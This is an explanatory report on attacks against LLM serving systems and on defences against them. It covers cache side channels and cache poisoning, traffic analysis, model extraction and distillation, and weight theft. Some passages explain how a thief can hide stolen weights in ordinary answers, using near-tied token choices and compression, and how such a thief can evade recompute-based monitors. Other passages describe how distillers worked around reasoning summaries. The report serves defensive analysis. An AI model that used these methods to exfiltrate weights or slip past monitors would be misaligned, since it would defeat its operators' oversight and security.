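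KVGov keeps the cache shared for a common opening and adds the salt only where prompts start to differ. Addagada estimates by calculation that this keeps 93 per cent of the cache's benefit when a 2,000-token opening is followed by 119 private tokens, and 63 per cent if the opening is 1,500 tokens. Addagada tested the defence only in simulation. The operator also has to decide where private text begins. The opening may be confidential, as the insurer's system prompt is, and an outsider could still test guesses at it. An operator could prevent this by using one salt for the insurer's opening and another for each handler's text.

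Salts don't work for semantic caches, which store finished answers and return them to anyone who asks a similar enough question. The leak is larger because a match skips the model. In Yan and Zhang's tests, an attacker trying to identify which of ten medical topics another user had asked about was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time. Mirage's delays reduced this to between 4 and 13 per cent, about the same as guessing. An operator can also give each customer a separate cache.

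### Caches that match text in any position

An ordinary prefix cache can't reuse a cached document when the text before it is different, so newer systems such as LMCache reuse cached chunks of text wherever they appear.

The older design, which reuses cached text only when everything before it also matches, gave some accidental protection. In *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much time the cache saved when an attacker correctly guessed a 300-token document. It saved 17.68 milliseconds if the attacker also knew the text in front of the document, but only 0.06 milliseconds, too little to notice, if the attacker did not. Matching in any position removes this protection. It also reveals the length of the hidden text, through the time the engine takes to recompute tokens that don't fill a whole chunk. Sun and colleagues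 used both effects to recover private text one token at a time, with as few as 63 requests per token. When the set of possible words was limited, they succeeded in up to 100 per cent of cases.

This kind of cache also lets an attacker change another customer's answer, because the keys and values stored for a chunk depend on the text that came before it. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker puts an optimised string of tokens in front of a text that many people use, such as a company's FAQ. The engine processes both and stores keys and values for the common text that have been influenced by the attacker's string. When another customer's prompt includes the common text, the engine reuses those keys and values, and the model gives the answer the attacker chose.

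A single attempt at the attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time on average. Some systems recompute part of each reused chunk to improve accuracy, but this didn't stop the attack. With two published methods of recomputing, models gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 75 to 100 per cent of cases. The questions had short factual answers, and for these tests the attacker had an identical copy of the model to practise on. Zhang and colleagues also report that the strings transfer to other models.

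No filter on the victim's prompt can detect the attack, because the prompt contains only the honest text. But the attack works only if customers share a cache that matches text in any position. Ordinary prefix caches are safe because the engine reuses a block only if everything before it is also identical. Giving each customer a separate cache would also prevent the attack, as would letting only the operator add common documents to the shared cache. Even without an attacker, reusing text in any position can make answers less accurate. On one set of questions, reuse without recomputation cut a model's accuracy from 73 to 58 per cent, and recomputing part of the text raised it only to between 66 and 68 per cent.

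### Redirecting the engine's memory

Wang and colleagues' BlockJack attack works even if the attacker's and victim's requests have no text in common. Engines such as vLLM keep a table of where each request's cached blocks are in memory. If an attacker changes one entry, the engine reads another customer's block instead. An attacker who changes their own entry can get the victim's information in the model's answer. If they change the victim's entry, the model uses the attacker's text to answer the victim.

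Wang and colleagues simulated the second case with 248 medical questions. A patient described serious symptoms, and the attacker sent a similar message about a mild complaint. Between 5.2 and 41.1 per cent of the altered answers recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the patient's question, depending on which model answered and which other model judged the answers.

To change the table, the attacker must run a program on the same physical machine as the engine; an API key is not enough. Wang and colleagues used Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads certain places in memory so rapidly that nearby bits flip. It works only if the machine's memory is susceptible. Predicting which entry to change is much easier on a server that has just started. On a susceptible desktop machine, the researchers exposed the victim's text in 3 of 10 attempts lasting up to 90 minutes each,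 and altered the victim's answer in 8 of 10. They made this easier by pausing the engine during the memory accesses and by using a privileged component to put the table in a vulnerable spot. They also ran the engine on an ordinary processor, whereas current versions of vLLM running on a graphics processor keep the table in that processor's memory by default.

BlockJack therefore shows that the table needs protection, but it is not yet a practical threat to most services. Providers that don't let customers run programs on their inference machines already block the route that Wang and colleagues used. vLLM's developers confirmed the flaw in September 2026 and proposed a patch that compares each entry with a separate record before using it. The patch stopped the corrupted entries that the researchers tried, but it added some work during inference.

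### What encrypted traffic reveals

Separate caches don't help against someone who watches the network. When the insurer's application receives an answer piece by piece, each piece travels as an encrypted message. Encryption hides the words but barely changes the length, so a longer piece makes a longer message. An internet provider, a government or somebody on the same wireless network can record the size of each message and the time between messages without an account and without sending anything. The model's provider can't detect this, because the recording leaves no trace in its logs.

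In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether such recordings reveal the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They also sent about 11,700 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the traffic alone. They tested the classifiers on versions of the question that weren't used in training. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the models, on a scale where random guessing scores about 50 and a perfect classifier scores 100. Sizes usually revealed more about the topic than timing did.

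Real surveillance is harder because the topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or assumed that only about one conversation in 10,000 would be about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations without any false alarms. Their data are too limited to establish that there would be none. Even if a classifier flagged none of 11,700 harmless conversations, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, an observer would get two or three false alarms for every 10,000 harmless conversations and find at most a fifth of the conversations about money laundering, so about 93 per cent of alarms would be false. McDonald and Bar Or also advise interpreting their estimates conservatively. However, an observer who records the same person for weeks can combine many weak signals, and the classifiers improved with more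 training data.

The researchers reported the problem to the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. The OpenAI and Microsoft fixes add random text of varying length to each message. All the results for the 28 models date from before these fixes.

| Countermeasure, tested on GPT-4o mini | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
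|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Padding leaves the timing visible, which may be why the score fell so little. McDonald and Bar Or still judge that the remaining risk is probably not practical with current techniques. On rare topics, even a small drop in accuracy can produce many more false alarms. Sending five tokens at a time worked much better for most other models they tried. At 30 tokens per second, text would then appear six times a second, which few readers would mind.

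The insurer can also protect itself without waiting for its provider to act. If its application requests complete answers instead of streamed ones, an observer sees only the total length and the total time. The claims handler then waits ten seconds for a 300-token answer, which is easier to justify for a letter about an illness than for a question about office hours.

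## Copying a model by querying it

A customer can copy much of a model from the answers to their own questions, without timing other people's prompts or watching the network.

People use the term "model theft" for distillation, extraction, and stealing the weight files. In distillation, the copier trains another model on the original's answers. The new model has some of the same skills but different weights. In extraction, the copier calculates some of the original's weights from the numbers the service returns. Both need only requests that the service accepts. Stealing the weight files gives the thief the complete model, but requires getting into the machines that hold them.

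### Calculating weights from answers

Extraction has worked on a small scale. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the interface customers used.

A model's final layer multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a matrix of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while *h* is only a few thousand, so the scores can't vary freely. If *h* were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, and anyone who had collected two that weren't multiples of each other could build all the others from them. Carlini and colleagues collected lists of scores for random prompts until new ones were only mixtures of the old ones. The number of lists they needed was *h*, the width of the model. The lists also gave them the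 matrix, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

The interface showed the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. By raising a few at a time, the researchers could work out the scores for the whole vocabulary. Recovering the layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured only the width, which OpenAI confirmed. They estimated that recovering the layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

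One layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, the corresponding matrix has about 262 million numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to copy the layers behind it, because those layers do more than simple multiplication.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the paper came out. One fix the paper suggests is to replace the adjustable scores with a list of tokens the model may not use, which stops the attack but removes a feature some honest customers use. Forbidding customers from both adjusting scores and seeing probabilities in the same request makes the attack about ten times as expensive. These are rules about what an account may do, so this kind of extraction is a conventional threat. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) has since studied the theory for models much simpler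 than the ones companies sell.

Carlini and colleagues left open whether extraction was more dangerous than distillation. So far, distillation has been a much larger problem.

### Distillation at scale

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at analysing data. It prepares 100,000 tasks, sends them to a stronger model and saves the answers. It then trains its own model to predict those answers token by token. Answers that include the reasoning are more useful, because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result. The company can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts, then train the weaker one to get higher grades.

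Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude this way. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. At the prices used earlier ($3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens), all 16 million exchanges would cost about $530,000 if each had 1,000 tokens in and 2,000 out.

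The prompts concentrated on particular skills. MiniMax's were about coding and tool use, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. An honest analyst might well send that prompt, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

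Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers known as transfer stations, which also trade in stolen keys. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes much larger campaigns. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times the February total for all three companies. It also attributes 23 million to Moonshot in the same months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

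Some companies collected answers without writing the prompts themselves. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude, passed off the answers as output from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of them for training. DeepSeek did the same with requests from some people who used its models through coding tools. Those customers didn't get the model they had asked for, and their data went to a company they hadn't chosen. One engineer's forwarded requests contained working credentials for several large Chinese companies.

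SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from applications and routing services that people used to reach Claude. Operators of transfer stations also often save and sell their users' conversations. If the insurer's developers bought cheap access from one of them, letters from the insurer's policyholders could end up in someone's training data.

### How much distillation explains

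The US government has taken a similar view to Anthropic's. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory, states that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting by late 2024 and probably with the Chinese government's awareness. It calls distillation the "critical core" of their AI development, and it calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

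The advisory is careless in places. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so at best DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 only for later versions. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use.

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and Anthropic and the three agencies all acknowledge that it is legitimate. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in a passage that thezvi quotes, uses the term "distillation attack" only for unauthorised, systematic copying that gets around controls such as regional restrictions. By that definition, the same training would be unobjectionable with permission. The use of stolen cards and keys for many of the accounts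 is a separate problem, because it harms people who have nothing to do with either company.

It is less clear how much distillation has helped. According to the advisory, companies that distil US models on this scale develop their own in significantly less time and spend less on training. But the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that Kratsios doubted the copies' abilities would hold up over time.

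Counts of exchanges don't show how much the companies' models improved. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected produced significant gains, so a large effect is plausible. Measuring it would require training the Chinese models again without the distilled data, which only their developers could do. Anthropic also competes with these companies and cites distillation as an argument for export controls it supports, so its estimate of their dependence on Claude deserves some caution. Its counts of accounts and requests come from its own logs and are probably more reliable.

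### Why limits on each account fail

Anthropic's September figures show how little each account has to do. The last row is the insurer's assistant, for comparison.

| Customer | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
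| The insurer | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 |

A limit of 1,000 requests per account per day would block half of the insurer's questions but none of the distillers' requests if they spread their traffic evenly. A limit of 100 would make the insurer's assistant useless, and Alibaba could have avoided it by using 30,000 accounts on its busiest day, which isn't far beyond the 20,000 that a single reseller ran at once. Token budgets have the same weakness because they also apply to each account separately.

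Banning accounts one by one doesn't work much better. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

### Linking accounts to one another

Providers therefore look for groups of accounts that seem to have the same owner. Accounts may share a payment card or a network address, become active at the same times, or send variations of one prompt. Each of these has innocent explanations, but a few hundred accounts that share several of them probably have one owner. The provider can then add up their usage as if they were one customer and ban them together.

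In February, Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing, which suggested that software was distributing the work among them. Anthropic used details attached to the requests to trace them to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In Moonshot's case, such details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

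The advisory recommends watching for other signals, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest. It also recommends that providers compare their observations. Zhipu, for example, collected answers to security exercises from another US company's best model and used Claude mainly to grade them, so neither provider saw the whole campaign. Comparing observations reduces customers' privacy, because somebody has to pool information about many customers' queries. Carlini and colleagues raised this objection to tracking extraction attempts across accounts.

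Honest heavy users can look much like distillers. Suppose the insurer gives each of its 100 claims handlers a separate key. All the keys share a payment method, become active at 9 a.m. and send prompts that begin with the same 8,000 tokens. On the day the assistant launches, their usage jumps from zero to 2,000 questions. A researcher who tests models can also look like a distiller, because they send thousands of similar prompts about one skill.

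Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, but that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests the classifiers block. If the rate applies to requests and errors are spread evenly across customers, the classifiers would block at most two of the insurer's questions a day. But errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, and a customer whose work resembles distillation could have far more requests blocked while most customers have none.

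Anthropic can also require suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and bans those that fail. The insurer could easily pass such a check, and a front company might too. Anthropic found that MiniMax had used a shell company with no obvious link to it to set up a reselling service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Distillation that depends on fake accounts is a conventional threat, and rules about identity and payment can stop it. Those rules can't stop a company from buying transcripts, as SenseTime did, because the people who wrote the prompts may have been ordinary users. Looking for similar prompts doesn't help detect the requests Moonshot forwarded, because real customers wrote them for their own purposes.

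### Making answers less useful for training

If a provider can't keep distillers out, it can try to give them less to learn from. Since Opus 4, Claude's interface has by default returned a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, so distillers have fewer of the steps between a question and its answer to train on.

An agent also reveals reasoning in the short passages it writes between tool calls, for example when it explains what it found in one file and why it will open another. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a defence in which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces every such passage of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase. The tool calls still work, but a distiller collects less of Claude's original wording.

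Anthropic tested the defences by training base models on transcripts from its live service and measuring how much the models improved. It counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement on coding, cyberattack or biology tasks.

| Skill | Benefit of training on the defended transcripts |
|---|---|
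| Coding as an agent | Clearly lower |
| Cyberattack | Clearly lower |
| Biology | Mixed results |

The rud.is summary gives no percentages, so the size of the drop is unclear. Anthropic judged the defences "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get around them. When the report's coverage ended in July, the paraphrasing applied only to Fable 5, and a bug had weakened it on one of the model's access routes for a few days after launch.

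Distillers tried to get around the summaries. Claude returns a coded reference to its full reasoning so that later requests in the same conversation can build on it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, submitted them in new conversations and got Claude to write the reasoning out. Another company tried different techniques in more than 12,000 requests, found a few that worked and used them in a larger campaign.

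Anthropic has responded by barring customers from changing the messages, tools or system prompt around a piece of reasoning during a conversation. The rule applies to new accounts on Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and to all accounts that use Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through the API. Some legitimate programs also edit earlier messages, so developers have to adapt those programs.

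Showing only summaries also makes errors harder for ordinary users to trace. If the insurer's assistant reports the wrong date for a claim, a developer who could read the full reasoning might find the line in the letter that caused the error, but a summary may leave that line out. thezvi accepts this drawback for the sake of preventing distillation.

A provider can also give suspected distillers worse answers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes an announcement that when Fable's classifiers suspected distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. The US advisory recommends a less open approach, subtly altering the answers so that training on them brings less benefit. Secrecy makes sense against companies that, according to the advisory, check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of such defences. But if the provider wrongly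 suspected the insurer, claims handlers would get worse answers and have no reason to doubt them. Openly switching to a weaker model seems better for any service on which people base decisions, even if a distiller who sees the notice then tries another account.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that its newest methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the company measured this by the number of reasoning tokens extracted. That is a large improvement if the estimate is right, although Anthropic can count only the distillation it recognises. A 99 per cent cut in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave 1.5 million, which is 150 times the number of transcripts at which Anthropic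 begins to count an attack as successful.

Zhipu wanted to copy Fable's skill at cyberattacks but gave up because of the model's stronger safeguards. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they considered the safeguards there weaker. A provider that protects only its newest model therefore leaves its older ones open to distillation.

Hiding a model's reasoning does little to stop others from training on its final answers, which have to stay correct for paying customers. It does even less to stop them from using the model as a grader. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi all used Claude to judge other models' work, and a grade is useful for training even without an explanation.

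## Theft of model weights and limits on outbound traffic

A thief who copies a model's weight files, rather than distilling its answers, can run the model itself without the provider's filters, logs or account bans. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites this danger to explain why the company's strictest security controls focus on the weights.

### Why a cap slows a thief

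A large model's weights may fill a terabyte, while a 300-token answer takes about a kilobyte. A thief could copy a terabyte in under 15 minutes over an uncapped 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

Suppose a provider answers 10 million requests a day with about 10 gigabytes of text. If a device at the edge of the data centre cuts off outbound traffic at 20 gigabytes a day, a thief who uses all the spare capacity needs 100 days to send a terabyte. The cap works even if the thief controls every inference server, as long as they don't also control the device that counts the traffic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2024 that providers set such caps at the minimum their customers need and compress answers to lower that minimum.

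The cap has to cover the whole data centre. If 10,000 servers each had a separate allowance, a thief could collect the full terabyte by sending only 100 megabytes from each.

A cap on outbound traffic slows a leak, which gives staff time to identify the thief. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can react to a leak that finishes in minutes, but staff may be able to stop one that lasts weeks. If a leak takes years, the model may be worthless by the time the thief has all of it.

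### RAND's levels and Anthropic's controls

How much protection model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. In 2024 Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make moderate or untargeted attempts |
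| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable cyber organisations, in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The same organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on the weights of its more capable models. Seven make the weights harder to reach. For example, an employee who wants access needs a second employee's approval, a hardware security key and a company-managed device. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and stolen credentials don't work from outside approved networks. Two controls make the weights harder to remove. One caps outbound bandwidth, and the other blocks writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. The tenth control is central logging with automatic anomaly detection.

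In May 2025 Anthropic had called its bandwidth caps preliminary. It expected to lower them until stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, and thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. It also found that setting the caps forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems. Neither description gives a figure for the cap, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

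Anthropic designed these controls to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It places three groups out of scope: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last term is misleading because Anthropic applies it to anyone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights, regardless of skill. The protection is therefore close to RAND's third level but leaves out some of the insiders that level includes.

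Anthropic has changed its reason for excluding states from the attackers its security policy covers. In 2025 it expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to states' ability to do harm. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against them would require more investment in security than it had yet made. The newer explanation is more candid but less reassuring, because states have the most to gain from a leading model and the best chance of stealing one.

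Anthropic's models also run in the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company's 2025 list of controls for such partners includes access approval, logging and protection against insiders, but not bandwidth caps. A strict cap in one data centre gives little protection if a thief can copy the same weights from another.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A thief who knows about the cap on outbound data will try to disguise the stolen weights as normal traffic, for example with steganography, which hides a message inside something that seems innocent.

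Suppose an intruder controls the inference engine and has an accomplice with a paid account who asks ordinary questions. As the engine writes each answer, two possible next words are often almost equally suitable, such as "replaced" and "changed" in a sentence about a bumper. The intruder makes the engine choose one word to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The accomplice, who knows the code, collects the bits from answers that look normal to anyone else.

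Attackers usually break in by conventional means, and some weight theft requires nothing more. A flaw in SGLang, for example, let strangers request a whole model. But attackers can also hide bits of the weights in valid answers sent to a valid account. Rules about addresses or permissions can't block these bits without also blocking honest answers, and a cap on outbound traffic only limits how many get out. Searching for odd patterns doesn't help much either. According to Rinberg and colleagues, a capable thief can also get past filters that use a language model to flag improbable text, by changing words only where the text will still look natural.

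### Recomputing answers with the same seed

The provider can detect a changed word by working out which word the engine should have chosen. To pick each token, an engine such as vLLM computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, divides it by a setting called the temperature, adds a random number, and takes the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token *i* with the largest (scoreᵢ ÷ temperature) + noiseᵢ

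A program generates the noise from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same noise. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore repeat the calculation and should get the same token.

Rinberg and colleagues propose that the provider log each prompt, answer and seed, and that a separate, trusted server recompute a random sample. If recomputing with the logged seed yields "replaced" by a wide margin but the customer received "changed", something is wrong. Checking an answer takes less processor time than generating it, because the trusted server already has the full text and can process it in one pass, as in prefill. For short texts, this uses the processors three to five times as efficiently as decode.

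The sample can be small. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Detection still depends on telling a deliberate change from an accidental one.

Servers that haven't been compromised sometimes choose a different token too. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many requests share the batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the server chooses. In Rinberg and colleagues' tests, this could happen at about 2 per cent of tokens. The checker has to accept either token in these cases, so a thief can hide data in the choice between them.

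If the checker accepts *k* tokens at a given position in an answer, the thief can send at most log₂ *k* bits there, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two. If 2 per cent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the thief can send at most 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 16 if any token in the vocabulary were allowed.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used 500 real chatbot questions as prompts and limited answers to 500 tokens. For the largest model, the check limited the thief to less than 0.5 per cent of the information the traffic could otherwise carry. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days to leak through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, instead of about one day.

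The 200-fold slowdown assumes that, without the check, a thief could fill all the traffic with stolen data. This would be easy to notice because the answers would be gibberish. If a thief who keeps the answers readable can use a tenth of the traffic, the leak takes ten days without the check and still takes 200 days with it, so the check slows the leak about 20-fold.

The check also detects problems unrelated to theft. It would probably have flagged the bug that made Claude choose wrong tokens in 2025. Rinberg and colleagues cite a parallel study in which the same method detected within 300 tokens that a provider was running a cheaper version of a model, with its weights rounded to 4 bits.

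### What the checker has to trust

The 200 days depend on several assumptions.

- The intruder hasn't taken over the checking server. That server also holds the weights, so it needs a strict outbound cap of its own. This is practical because it only has to send out a verdict.
- A secure log records every answer that leaves, along with its prompt and seed, and the intruder can't alter it.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the server will check.
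- The intruder can't choose the seeds. Otherwise they could try one seed after another until an honest answer happened to carry the right bits.
- The intruder has no other way out, such as varying the delay between tokens.

The log may be the weakest point. An intruder who moves from the inference server into other systems, as the one at NEAR AI did, might reach the log. Keeping it at the gateway and letting the engine send only answers there would make that harder. The log also contains text that many customers don't want a provider to keep. A provider could ease this concern by checking its sample within minutes and then deleting everything that looked normal.

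### Combining weak evidence

A single wrong token is weak evidence of theft. Rinberg and colleagues put their false-positive rate below 1 per cent in one place and at 0.01 per cent in another. At 1 per cent, a 300-token answer would contain three false alarms on average. At 0.01 per cent, there would be one false alarm in about every 33 answers, or 300,000 a day for a provider that serves 10 million answers daily. Both rates are too high for an operator to investigate every flagged token, and Rinberg and colleagues leave operators to decide how to combine the flags.

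Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a way to do so. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each checked answer by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a wrong token that rounding is unlikely to explain, and 0 if it doesn't. The value *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a token, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If *q* is 0.02 and λ is 10, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 10.8 and a normal one multiplies it by 0.8. The score soon falls back after an isolated suspicious answer but rises quickly if they recur. The monitor keeps seven such scores, for tokens wrong by different margins, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200.

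With these settings, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. This limit holds only while prompts and software remain similar to those used to set *q*, so a provider would have to recalibrate after a software update or a large change in what customers ask.

On four models, the monitor caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seeds, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and never flagged honest traffic. An alarm that sounded at the first token in Rinberg and colleagues' most serious category missed all of these thieves and went off on every honest stream. It missed the thieves because they chose only likely tokens, which that category excludes, and it flagged honest streams because rounding occasionally changed an unlikely token.

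A thief who knows the seeds can hide data only in near-ties, where honest servers also make mistakes. On the model Qwen3-32B, the monitor took a median of 85 answers to detect such a thief sending 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed one who sent 0.030 bits per token for 250 answers, because honest servers running that model made more mistakes of the same kind.

At 0.030 bits per token, a 300-token answer carries about 9 bits. Sending out a terabyte would take about 240 years, even if all 10 million daily answers went to accomplices. But fewer than 30 answers could carry a 256-bit encryption key. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief might first copy an encrypted backup of the weights, which may be less well guarded, and then need only the key. Providers should therefore keep the keys in hardware that uses them without revealing them.

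### Compressing the weights first

A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. Providers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed versions to work well immediately, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups. They then did the same with the remaining errors, up to four times. To repair the compressed model, they trained it further on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data.

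They also give a formula for how long a leak takes. In days, it is

size ÷ (compression × daily traffic per account × accounts × usable share)

where a compression of 16 means that the weights shrink to a sixteenth. Brown and colleagues instead multiply the size by the fraction that remains, which gives the same result. If the daily chance of detection is *p*, the thief has a (1 − *p*)ᵀ chance of finishing a leak of *T* days unnoticed.

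The amount of traffic per account matters as much as compression. Brown and colleagues consider a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes, and a thief who controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of what they receive. With their traffic estimates, the formula gives these times:

| What each account receives daily | Traffic per account | Original weights | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
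| 10 pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 375 days |
| Text and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 30 megabytes | 6 days | 9 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 4 hours | 14 minutes |

A service that sends video needs so much bandwidth that a cap on total outbound traffic offers little protection. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate servers from the ones that produce speech and video. The language model's servers then need to send out only text, so their cap can stay low.

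The evidence for 16-fold compression comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Brown and colleagues reduced each weight from 16 bits to 1.15, which is closer to 14-fold. After repair, the model scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original and about 25 per cent for guessing. When compressed to the same size with AQLM, an established method, the model did no better than guessing.

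The copy's prediction error on ordinary text was 3.69, compared with 3.28 for the original, so it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability. A thief who wants a model for long, difficult tasks might find the damage more serious than the test score suggests.

The larger model that Brown and colleagues tested, Qwen2-7B, lost more. Its score fell from 70.5 per cent to 65.5 per cent at about 5-fold compression and to 48.5 per cent at about 11-fold. It had only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison isn't fair, but the result doesn't support the idea that larger models lose less when compressed. That idea and the paper's 160-fold figure are based on how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals. They didn't test whether a 70-billion-weight model still works after 160-fold compression.

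Compression can undo much of what recomputing achieves. If a thief shrinks a terabyte of weights 16-fold, the leak takes 12.5 days instead of 200. With a 1 per cent chance of detection each day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed rises from 13 to 88 per cent. At 5-fold compression, for which there is better evidence in larger models, the leak takes about 40 days and the thief's chance is about 67 per cent.

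These figures may still make theft look easier than it is. Many providers already serve models at half or a quarter of their original size, and a thief can shrink an 8-bit model only about half as much as a 16-bit one. The formula also leaves out the computing time needed to compress weights on a hijacked server, which the provider's monitoring might detect.

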